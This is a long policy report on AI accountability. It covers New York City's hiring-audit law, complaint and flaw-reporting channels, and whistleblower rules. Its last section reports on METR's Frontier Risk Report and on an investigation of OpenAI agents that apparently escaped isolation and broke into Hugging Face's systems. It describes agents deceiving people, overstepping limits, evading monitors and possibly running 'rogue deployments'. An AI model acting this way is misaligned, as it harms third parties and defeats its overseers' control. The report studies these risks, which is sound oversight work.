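This makes the favourable published results hard to interpret. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the earlier study found 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.80. The software may have treated groups fairly evenly, but employers with good results also had more reason to publish, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern. Without audits from the employers that published none, nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

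The later, longer search by Gerchick and colleagues didn't resolve the matter. It found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98% of them use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software uses some form of automation or AI, but not all of it ranks people, and not every company uses the output in a way that the law covers. The gap is still large enough to justify an investigation by someone with the power to demand records.

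### The state checks the city's work

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the resulting December 2025 report in detail. Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff interviewed city officials, read their procedures, tested the complaint system and repeated one of the department's compliance checks.

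In that check, the department reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, drawn from lists by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. It found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

The 17 were potential violations, and one company may have had several. Even so, the difference is hard to explain by judgment alone. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own formal "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which was available to give technical help. The sample was also favourable to the city, because all 32 companies had at least published something. The check couldn't show how many others were using covered software without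 an audit.

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department was not a "subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources when the law passed. The department favoured an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints. This reasonably explains a slow start, but it explains less well why the department did not consult the office that had technical staff.

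Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's staff thought proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The department defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources, which suggests money was the main obstacle. It could at least have read every published audit and noted when each expired, since neither task requires special powers.

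### Two complaints in two years

The department received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general line for information and complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and one told a caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. Its online instructions were also unclear.

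Misrouted calls probably explain only a small part of why so few complaints arrived. If three-quarters of real complaints were also misrouted, the two received would imply about eight in total. That estimate is very rough, but even several times as many would be few for a city the size of New York, so most people who might have had grounds to complain apparently never tried.

One likely reason is that they didn't know software had assessed them. A rejection letter seldom explains how the employer reached its decision, and many applicants get no reply at all. The required notice is supposed to tell them, but an employer can post it on a careers page that someone applying through a job board never visits. The department's FAQ says that a complaint should include the name and type of the tool, but an applicant would have trouble supplying either if the employer broke the law by giving no notice.

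Applicants may also misunderstand what they can complain about. The department handles missing audits, summaries and notices. Someone who suspects that the software discriminated against them has to go to the city's Commission on Human Rights, a different body. An applicant's natural complaint, that the decision was unfair, is therefore one that the department will refer elsewhere. (The design of complaint systems more generally is a separate subject.)

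A low number of complaints is thus poor evidence that employers are obeying the law. City officials relied on this evidence early on. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that, according to a department spokesman, complaints drove enforcement and none had arrived. Under that approach, employers that told applicants nothing were the least likely to be investigated.

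### What better enforcement could fix

If the department had the staff to inspect every employer in the city, it could catch companies that used covered software without an audit and reject audits by people with a stake in the vendor. It would no longer depend on applicants to discover violations. The number of published audits would probably increase, perhaps by a lot.

Inspectors still couldn't penalise an employer for giving the software's score slightly less weight than another factor. To make that possible, the city would have to change the definition, for instance to cover any tool whose score affects who advances. It could also make employers file a short explanation when they decide that a tool is exempt. Inspectors could check these filings, and researchers could at last estimate how many employers use such tools.

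Inspections would not change what an audit measures either. A company could publish a poor impact ratio, or a flattering pooled one, and still comply fully. A pass mark would have drawbacks. With few applicants, a ratio can fall below 0.80 by chance, and an employer could reach the mark without making the software any better at identifying good candidates. Requiring an explanation and a repeat test after a low ratio would be more flexible, and requiring separate results for each employer would make the test harder to evade.

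The published evidence cannot show whether employers' discretion or weak enforcement accounts for most of the missing audits, because either one results in a website with no audit on it. The narrow criteria are a separate problem, because they would limit what applicants can learn from the audits even if every employer published one.

### The city's response and the events of 2026

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this was not very reassuring because it had done little checking. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and tracking, more technical help, and checks on whether employers renewed their audits each year. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where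 appropriate.

But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a way to find violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found, though it said it might review some. These refusals matter more than the number of recommendations it accepted, because better handling of complaints won't help much if few people know enough to make one.

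The department's leadership has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months of its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the department has gained money, staff and a Research and Analytics Division, and its priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use before the department asks. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) also warns employers not to assume that little visible enforcement means low risk. Lawyers who sell compliance advice have an interest in giving such warnings, but the extra staff at least remove part of the department's earlier excuse.

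The basic rules appear unchanged. In August 2026, the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still linked to the original law, rule and FAQ, and still said enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023. But it explained which violations people could report and offered an online form that required no account. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

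Introduced in May, the New York City Council bill *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints about unlawful uses of AI. According to Hoodline, the office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. It would give applicants a clearer place to complain and might employ the experts the department lacked. It would still depend on someone noticing a violation, unless it also searched for employers that had published nothing.

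## How should people be able to report harm from AI, and who acts on the reports?

Suppose the auditor of the retailer's hiring software finishes in February, and in March the vendor updates the program that extracts text from applications. The new version sometimes drops part-time jobs. The next bias audit is eleven months away and may still miss the fault, because it compares pass rates by sex and race, while the fault affects anyone who has worked part-time. Applicants could report the problem much sooner, since they know what they wrote and can tell when a rejection makes no sense.

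Companies' own monitoring has gaps too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people may have included company staff, so the figure doesn't measure public complaints, but it suggests that automated monitors miss a lot. Companies also tend to look for the problems that worry their customers. Raji and colleagues point out that developers of policing software naturally attend to the police who use it, while the residents it affects may want something quite different.

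### Complaints, incident reports, flaw reports and disclosures

People with very different knowledge and motives report problems with AI, and a channel that suits one group may be useless to another.

| Type of report | Who sends it | What the sender usually wants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Someone the system has affected | An explanation or a remedy | An applicant asks why the software rejected her |
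| Incident report | The developer or operator | To meet a legal duty | The vendor tells a regulator that its update lost parts of thousands of applications |
| Flaw report | An outside researcher | A fix, and often credit for the discovery | A researcher shows that hidden white text raises any application's score |
| Employee disclosure | Someone inside the company | An investigation, and protection from dismissal | An engineer reveals that managers knew about the lost jobs in April |

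*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and an incident as a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A researcher can therefore report a flaw before it harms anyone. A person making a complaint usually knows that something went wrong but not what caused it. A form that asks her for the technical cause will deter her, but a flaw report without technical detail may be impossible to act on.

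### One complaint from start to finish

Ines, an invented applicant, applies to the retailer in April for a job as a shift supervisor. She has nine years of shop experience, five of them part-time, and the advertisement asks for six. She receives a rejection eleven minutes after applying.

The rejection email should tell the applicant that software scored her application and link to a complaint form, so that she gets the information when she needs it. New York City requires only a general notice on a careers page.

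Ines should have to fill in only one form, and it should be short. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know what reporting options existed, so a job applicant has little chance of finding the right one. FLARE-AI, the reporting system they built in response, requires only six answers, and its further questions depend on earlier answers. Security researchers who tried early versions noticed that some questions lacked an "unknown" option. Ines would need that option even more, because she doesn't know which company made the software. A telephone line would help people who can't easily use a web form.

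The agency that runs the form asks Ines for what she has, namely the advertisement, her application and the rejection. It doesn't expect her to prove what went wrong, because the retailer and the vendor hold the records that would show it. These include the extracted text, her score, the cut-off and the version of the software in use that day. The agency should tell both companies at once to keep those records, since a routine deletion could end the investigation. (In a few cases a form must tell people not to attach the evidence. Possessing images of child sexual abuse can be a crime even for someone trying to report them, yet Longpre and colleagues found guidance about this on only one of the 12 forms.)

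Ines immediately receives a reference number, the name of the body handling her case and a date by which she will hear more. Without these, she couldn't tell whether the investigation was slow or her form had been lost.

Next, someone has to decide how urgent the complaint is. It helps to ask whether anyone is in danger now, whether the company can still undo the harm, and whether the same fault is probably affecting other people. A report that a medical chatbot is recommending double doses should go ahead of Ines's complaint, but hers shouldn't wait for months, because the retailer will fill the job in three weeks. The agency should never discard a complaint because it scored low for urgency. Sidhu and colleagues describe an argument that all incidents should be reported because some harms look insignificant one at a time but become severe when added together.

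The complaint then has to reach a body that can demand records and order a change. If one agency enforces discrimination law and another enforces the rules on AI audits, as in New York City, whichever agency receives her form should send it to the other and tell her it has done so.

The retailer has 15 days to answer. A reply that its software "meets industry standards" shouldn't count, because Ines asked about her own application. The retailer has to send her the text that the software extracted, which is missing two of her jobs. With those jobs restored, her score rises from 58 to 74, above the cut-off of 65, so the retailer invites her to an interview.

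A private remedy for Ines doesn't help the other applicants, most of whom never complained. The agency therefore publishes an entry that names the employer, the software, the type of fault and the outcome, but not Ines. Over four months, the agency receives 24 similar complaints about the same software, from applicants to five employers.

### From complaints to an audit

An auditor who compares those complaints by number alone could focus on the wrong company. Suppose 12 concern the retailer, which had 60,000 applicants, and 6 concern a hotel chain, which had 5,000. The retailer has 2 complaints per 10,000 applicants and the hotel chain has 12. The hotel chain's software may be set up worse, or the chain may tell applicants more clearly how to complain.

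That second possibility is a general problem with complaint figures. A rough formula is:

complaints = people harmed × share who learn that software was involved × share of those who complain

If the fault harmed 3,000 applicants, and 40% of them read the notice and 2% of those readers complained, the agency would receive 24 complaints (3,000 × 0.40 × 0.02). If the employers hid the notice so that only 5% read it, the same fault would produce 3 complaints. New York City's reliance on complaints had this weakness, because the number of complaints depended on how visible employers made the notice.

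For this reason, complaints are more useful to an auditor for deciding where to look than for measuring how much harm a system does. Raji and colleagues observe that public inspectors lack the staff to visit everyone, so they more often start from a complaint or an estimate of risk. An AI regulator could do the same under a published rule. For instance, ten similar complaints about one product within 90 days, or one credible report of a serious injury, would lead to a review of the company's records. Publishing the rule would make it harder for the regulator to ignore a pattern of complaints. A competitor who invented ten complaints would gain little, because they would lead only to a review, not a penalty.

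In Ines's case, the regulator appoints an auditor to check whether the extracted text matches the applications received since March. Of 500 applications chosen at random, 120 include part-time work. The software lost at least one job from 42 of those 120 (35%), but from only 8 of the other 380 (2%). The yearly bias audit wouldn't have produced this evidence, because it never compares extracted text with the original. The auditor knew what to check because of the complaints, and the audit showed how common the fault was among people who hadn't complained.

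### Six million complaints about financial companies

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) already runs much of this process for complaints about lenders, banks, debt collectors and credit reporting companies. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bureau received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025. It sent 90% of them to companies, nearly always within a day. It referred 3% to other regulators and found the remaining 7% not actionable. A company has 15 days to answer, or 60 if it first explains the delay. Companies met these deadlines for 99.6% of the complaints.

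A prompt answer doesn't always help the person who complained. Companies reported giving relief other than money, such as correcting a credit record or stopping unwanted calls, in 37% of cases. They gave only an explanation in 53% and paid money in fewer than 1%. The payments came to about $105 million, a figure the companies supplied and the CFPB didn't verify. Companies also failed to respond on time to 31% of complaints about student loans.

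The bureau confirms that the person complaining has a relationship with the company but doesn't check whether the allegations are accurate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB private education loan ombudsman receives record number of complaints* (2026). That is probably unavoidable with millions of complaints. An AI complaint system of similar size would also have to leave most individual disputes for the company to answer and use its investigators for serious cases and patterns across complaints.

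Annual complaints grew from about 352,400 in 2019 to nearly 3.2 million in 2024, then more than doubled in 2025. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total. Without it, the bureau would have received about 829,000 complaints, a far more manageable number. People in Mississippi sent about 87 times as many complaints as people in Vermont (about 121,300 compared with 1,400), although Mississippi has less than five times as many residents. Credit problems may well be more common in Mississippi, but a gap that large probably also reflects who knows about the system and who encourages people to use it.

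In June 2026 the CFPB announced changes to its complaint portal. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the agency blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for misusing the system. The annual report offers some support for this. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud and 302,200 because they had already answered the same complaint. But one credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns. Its competitors do much the same business, so the total may depend heavily on how readily that one company suspects fraud.

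Americans for Financial Reform, a consumer group, argues that people have a right to choose where to complain first. It adds that more than 2 million people got relief through credit reporting complaints in 2025, though that number appears to count complaints, and one person can send several. The system probably still corrected a very large number of credit records, and stricter rules for filing complaints could exclude people whose records contain real errors along with those who abuse the system.

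For more than a decade the bureau also published people's own accounts of their problems if they agreed, but in August 2026 it announced that it would stop. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, reports the bureau's explanation that the accounts were one-sided and gave "a less-than-representative sample". Jacobs, a data reporter at ProPublica, had repeatedly used the accounts to find subjects to investigate, and the newsroom's stories drew on complaints, including some about a tribal loan company. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, also opposes the change.

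The bureau is right that the accounts aren't representative, so nobody should use them to estimate how common a problem is. But a reporter or auditor looking for a new kind of fault doesn't need a representative sample. Ines's remark that the software seemed to have ignored her part-time work would be more useful to an auditor than an entry under "unfair rejection".

### Cars and medical devices

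American drivers send tens of thousands of complaints a year to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In 2007, an official there proposed investigating why airbags had failed to open in crashes of two small General Motors cars. The proposal cited 29 complaints and four fatal crashes, but a review panel saw no clear trend and declined to open an investigation. The cause was an ignition switch that could slip out of position and cut the power to the airbags. The agency already held a police report that had linked the switch to the airbag failures. General Motors began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths. The agency had enough complaints to be suspicious, but nobody connected them with the technical evidence. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it kept complaints in one office and its engineers in another.

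US law makes companies and hospitals responsible for most reporting of harm from medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, which receives more than two million reports a year. Patients and doctors can also report voluntarily. The agency warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified and that nobody can work out how often a problem occurs from them alone.

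Compulsory reporting can still miss a serious harm for years. In 1991, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first allowed the sale of power morcellators, surgical tools that cut tissue into small pieces and could spread an undetected cancer inside the patient's body. A 2017 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the FDA had received no reports of such spread until December 2013, around the time a patient, herself a doctor, made her case public. The FDA issued a warning the following April. Hospitals may not have linked the later cancer to the device, and an employer could likewise fail to recognise a software error.

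*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) explains that a database of AI incidents can't measure risk without information on how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents. For self-driving cars, compulsory reports make it possible to calculate incidents per distance travelled. Ten crashes in 100,000 miles is a far worse record than ten in 10 million. The equivalent of distance for hiring software would be the number of applications it scored, which an employer could easily supply.

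### California's channel for catastrophes

California has opened a reporting channel to the public, but only for extreme events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach of "trust but verify". Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

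- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

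"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

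Ines's complaint falls far short of this. The definition also wouldn't normally cover the death of one person who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it. CalMatters (2025) points out that the law also leaves out AI systems that governments use to score people in ways that can lead to a denial of services. The deception category is the broadest in one respect, because it doesn't require harm to have occurred, but an outsider is very unlikely to see a model deceiving its developer.

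A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. Members of the public can use the same reporting system and must give the date, a short description, and the reasons the event qualifies. They must also say whether it involved a model used inside the company, which most people couldn't know.

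The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The law doesn't require the office to acknowledge a report, forward the report to the developer for an answer or tell the sender what happened. The office may pass reports to other state agencies or the federal government, but it doesn't have to. SB 53 requires each developer to give people a way to contact it, but doesn't require the developer to reply.

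The public can't yet judge how well the channel works. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where Cal OES links to its confidential reporting portal, doesn't list the number of reports received. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, partly because the details could endanger public safety. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary that leaves out names, trade secrets and anything that could weaken a developer's cybersecurity. The summary could still include how many reports came from the public and how many of those the office reviewed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

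### Complaints in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives people a more general right to complain. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that a person or company has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article doesn't guarantee the complainant a remedy. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them when certain high-risk AI systems played a part. Hiring is one of the high-risk uses, so an applicant like Ines could benefit from both articles. However, most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems have yet to take effect, and it is too early to know how well authorities will handle complaints.

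The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 differ on which incidents companies must report. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a "serious incident" under the AI Act includes one person's death or serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. This definition covers far more of the harm that ordinary people might suffer than SB 53 does, but it leaves out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone, which SB 53 includes. Companies will have 2 days to report disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other incidents.

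The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms, many of which use AI to remove posts or suspend accounts. A user can challenge such a decision through the platform's internal complaint system, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. A user who thinks the platform has broken the Act can also complain to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. These channels suit someone whose account an algorithm has closed, but they wouldn't help most people with a complaint about an employer, a bank or a hospital.

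### Public incident databases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of alleged harms and near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents from the news media. These databases include many events that fall outside SB 53, and researchers can search them without a company's permission.

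Incident databases are much less useful to a person who wants a remedy, because their editors can't order anyone to correct a decision or hand over records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that such databases contain only what people have published or volunteered. They lack logs of the AI system's activity, details of how it works and information about the tools it used. An auditor could learn from them that hiring software had lost people's work history before, but would usually have to investigate the cause from scratch.

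Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because the same fault can recur or spread across many users of one model. The 24 complaints about Ines's employer and the others could count as one incident, five or 24. Recording how many faults occurred and how many people they affected would avoid most of the confusion.

### Flaw reports and safe harbour

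Until recently, the main options for researchers who found a flaw in an AI model were to email the developer, who might not reply, or to post the flaw on social media, where attackers could also read it. Shayne Longpre of MIT calls the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI that it was unclear whom to warn about a flaw in a model that other companies had built into their products.

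In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a common system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. According to the Knight Institute's *Responsible AI regulation supporting independent researchers*, the proposal had 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes the proposal's three parts: a standard report, protection for researchers and a shared centre for disclosure.

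The standard report contains what a developer needs to reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is. It comes with rules of conduct borrowed from computer security, such as protecting users' privacy and not harming them. For the trick with hidden white text, a researcher would list the software version, the exact text, the scores with and without it, and the number of attempts. Without those details, the vendor could waste days trying to reproduce the result.

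A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. Many AI companies' terms restrict attempts to probe or reverse-engineer their models, so a researcher who tests one may risk a lawsuit or lose access. The proposal asks companies not to sue or cut off people who act in good faith. Legislators may also have to act. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that existing law covered security testing but needed to cover research into other AI problems, such as bias and harmful outputs. Even a company that has made the promise can decide after an embarrassing finding that the researcher broke the rules, so an outside body would be a better judge of whether they did.

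The third part, a Disclosure Coordination Center, would send reports of flaws to every affected company and track how each responded. A trick that works on one model often works on others with similar training or design. If the researcher tells only one vendor about the white text, applicants can still use it on competitors' products.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built a form that can send one report to many developers, databases and security agencies. They had found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, so without such a form, anyone reporting a flaw had to contact each company separately. The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

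By default, the system keeps no copy of the reports. This makes it a less attractive target for attackers who want a list of unfixed flaws, but it also means that whoever receives the reports has to track the repairs. The system also doesn't format reports for regulators. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Ines could describe her case on the form, since it accepts incidents of every kind, but developers and database editors couldn't require the retailer to reconsider her.

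### Employees who know first

An employee may know about a danger long before outsiders do. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not forbid these employees from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company, or punish them for doing so. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules for developers.

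Large developers must also give employees a way to make disclosures anonymously within the company. The person who made the disclosure gets monthly updates on the investigation, a good feature that the public's channel lacks. The company's officers and directors see the disclosures at least once a quarter, but if an employee has accused one of them, the company does not have to share that disclosure with the accused.

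If an employee sues over retaliation, she has to show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof gives her a realistic chance, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and can make it pay her legal fees if she wins.

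The protection is narrow in other ways. An engineer who works on advertising and sees a dangerous test result isn't a covered employee, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The definition doesn't mention outside evaluators. SB 53 also wouldn't protect an employee of the hiring software vendor who knew about the lost jobs, because the vendor isn't a frontier developer and the harm isn't catastrophic.

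### Floods, privacy and retaliation

The CFPB's experience gives agencies reason to fear a flood of weak reports. AI can also write complaints, so one person could send thousands that look different. An agency can reduce such reports without demanding technical proof, for instance by asking for a job application number and verifying it with the employer. Software could group similar complaints, while staff check samples and read every report of serious injury. A fee would reduce the number further, but it would deter someone just turned down for a job more than a firm that sends complaints for profit.

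An agency should also distinguish repeated complaints by one person from similar complaints by many people. Ten applicants reporting the same missing jobs give the agency its best evidence of a pattern, whereas ten copies of the same form from Ines add nothing beyond the first.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the evidence that helps an investigator is often personal. Ines's application contains her address and may explain a gap for medical treatment, and a complaint about a chatbot may include a private conversation. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has disguised or combined the data. An agency could publish the type of fault and the outcome in every case, but publish a person's account only with her consent and after someone has checked it for identifying details. The agency might have to withhold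 more if the employer is small, since there may have been only one applicant for the job.

Anonymous reporting protects people from retaliation, but it makes complaints harder to resolve. Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 systems they surveyed allowed it. An employee who complains about scheduling software may fear losing shifts, and Ines may want to apply to the retailer again. But the retailer can't correct her score without knowing which application is hers. The agency could take her name and withhold it from the retailer until she agrees to seek an individual remedy. If she never agrees, the agency could still count her complaint towards an audit, and the auditor could include her application in a larger sample so the retailer wouldn't know who had complained.

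## What have outside reviewers of leading AI companies been allowed to examine?

Members of the public can complain about AI products they come across, but they have no access to the models that frontier developers keep for internal use. Outside researchers published two reviews of such models in 2026. In May, METR released its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed whether AI agents at four companies could act beyond their developers' control. In August, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported on a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The companies took part in both reviews voluntarily, so they had a say in what the reviewers could examine.

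### The Frontier Risk Report

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. Backlist adds that METR could read the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and that each company received a private report. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, describes the project as a pilot on "loss-of-control risks".

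Anthropic also let a METR researcher work inside the company for three weeks, with access to internal systems, to test some of the software that monitors its agents. METR's summary describes no similar test at the other three companies.

METR divided its questions into means, motive and opportunity. To test what the agents could do, it used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

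To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. There were dozens, according to The Decoder. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

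The test at Anthropic provided some of the evidence on opportunity. The METR researcher, acting in place of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model's chain of thought is the nearest equivalent to those notes, so METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat.

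That conclusion holds only if a model has to write down its reasoning and the writing is a fair guide to what it will do. METR had information about the models' design showing that the most capable ones couldn't reason at length without writing it out. It also ran experiments on how misleading the written reasoning could be. But it relied on the companies' own statements about whether they had deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. An auditor at AAL-1, the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels, would do the same.

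METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

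The Frontier Risk Report covered only harm that AI agents might intentionally cause within an AI company, so it didn't assess whether customers could misuse a model, whether someone could steal one, or whether a product treats people fairly. The companies also chose which non-public evidence METR could publish.

Its main advantage over earlier reviews was that it assessed whole companies. METR considers this a more promising approach to risks from misbehaving models than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale. The break-in at Hugging Face soon provided an example. On June 26, METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release. Less than three weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in, but most of the agents involved ran on a different model, which OpenAI never intended to release.

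### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face's working systems between July 11 and July 13.

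Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20, and it said so publicly on July 21.

METR published a plan on July 28 for outside investigations of this kind. The next day it agreed to terms with OpenAI for a much narrower investigation.

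### Seven questions about the agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the questions the investigators could ask: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they concealed their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added a seventh question, about whether ExploitGym had contributed. The question was fair, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, but it also directed attention to a possible cause outside OpenAI's control.

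All seven questions concern the agents or the test. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned remedies. It also left out three topics from METR's July plan: whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

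OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the investigators read were from July 7 onwards. That period excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, which began in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

The investigators took no payment, in line with METR's policy, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request datasets. They also couldn't query the main model, which powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could only read what the model had done, not test what it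 would do under different instructions.

### How two days became six

The original plan was to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators started on the evening of July 29 with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

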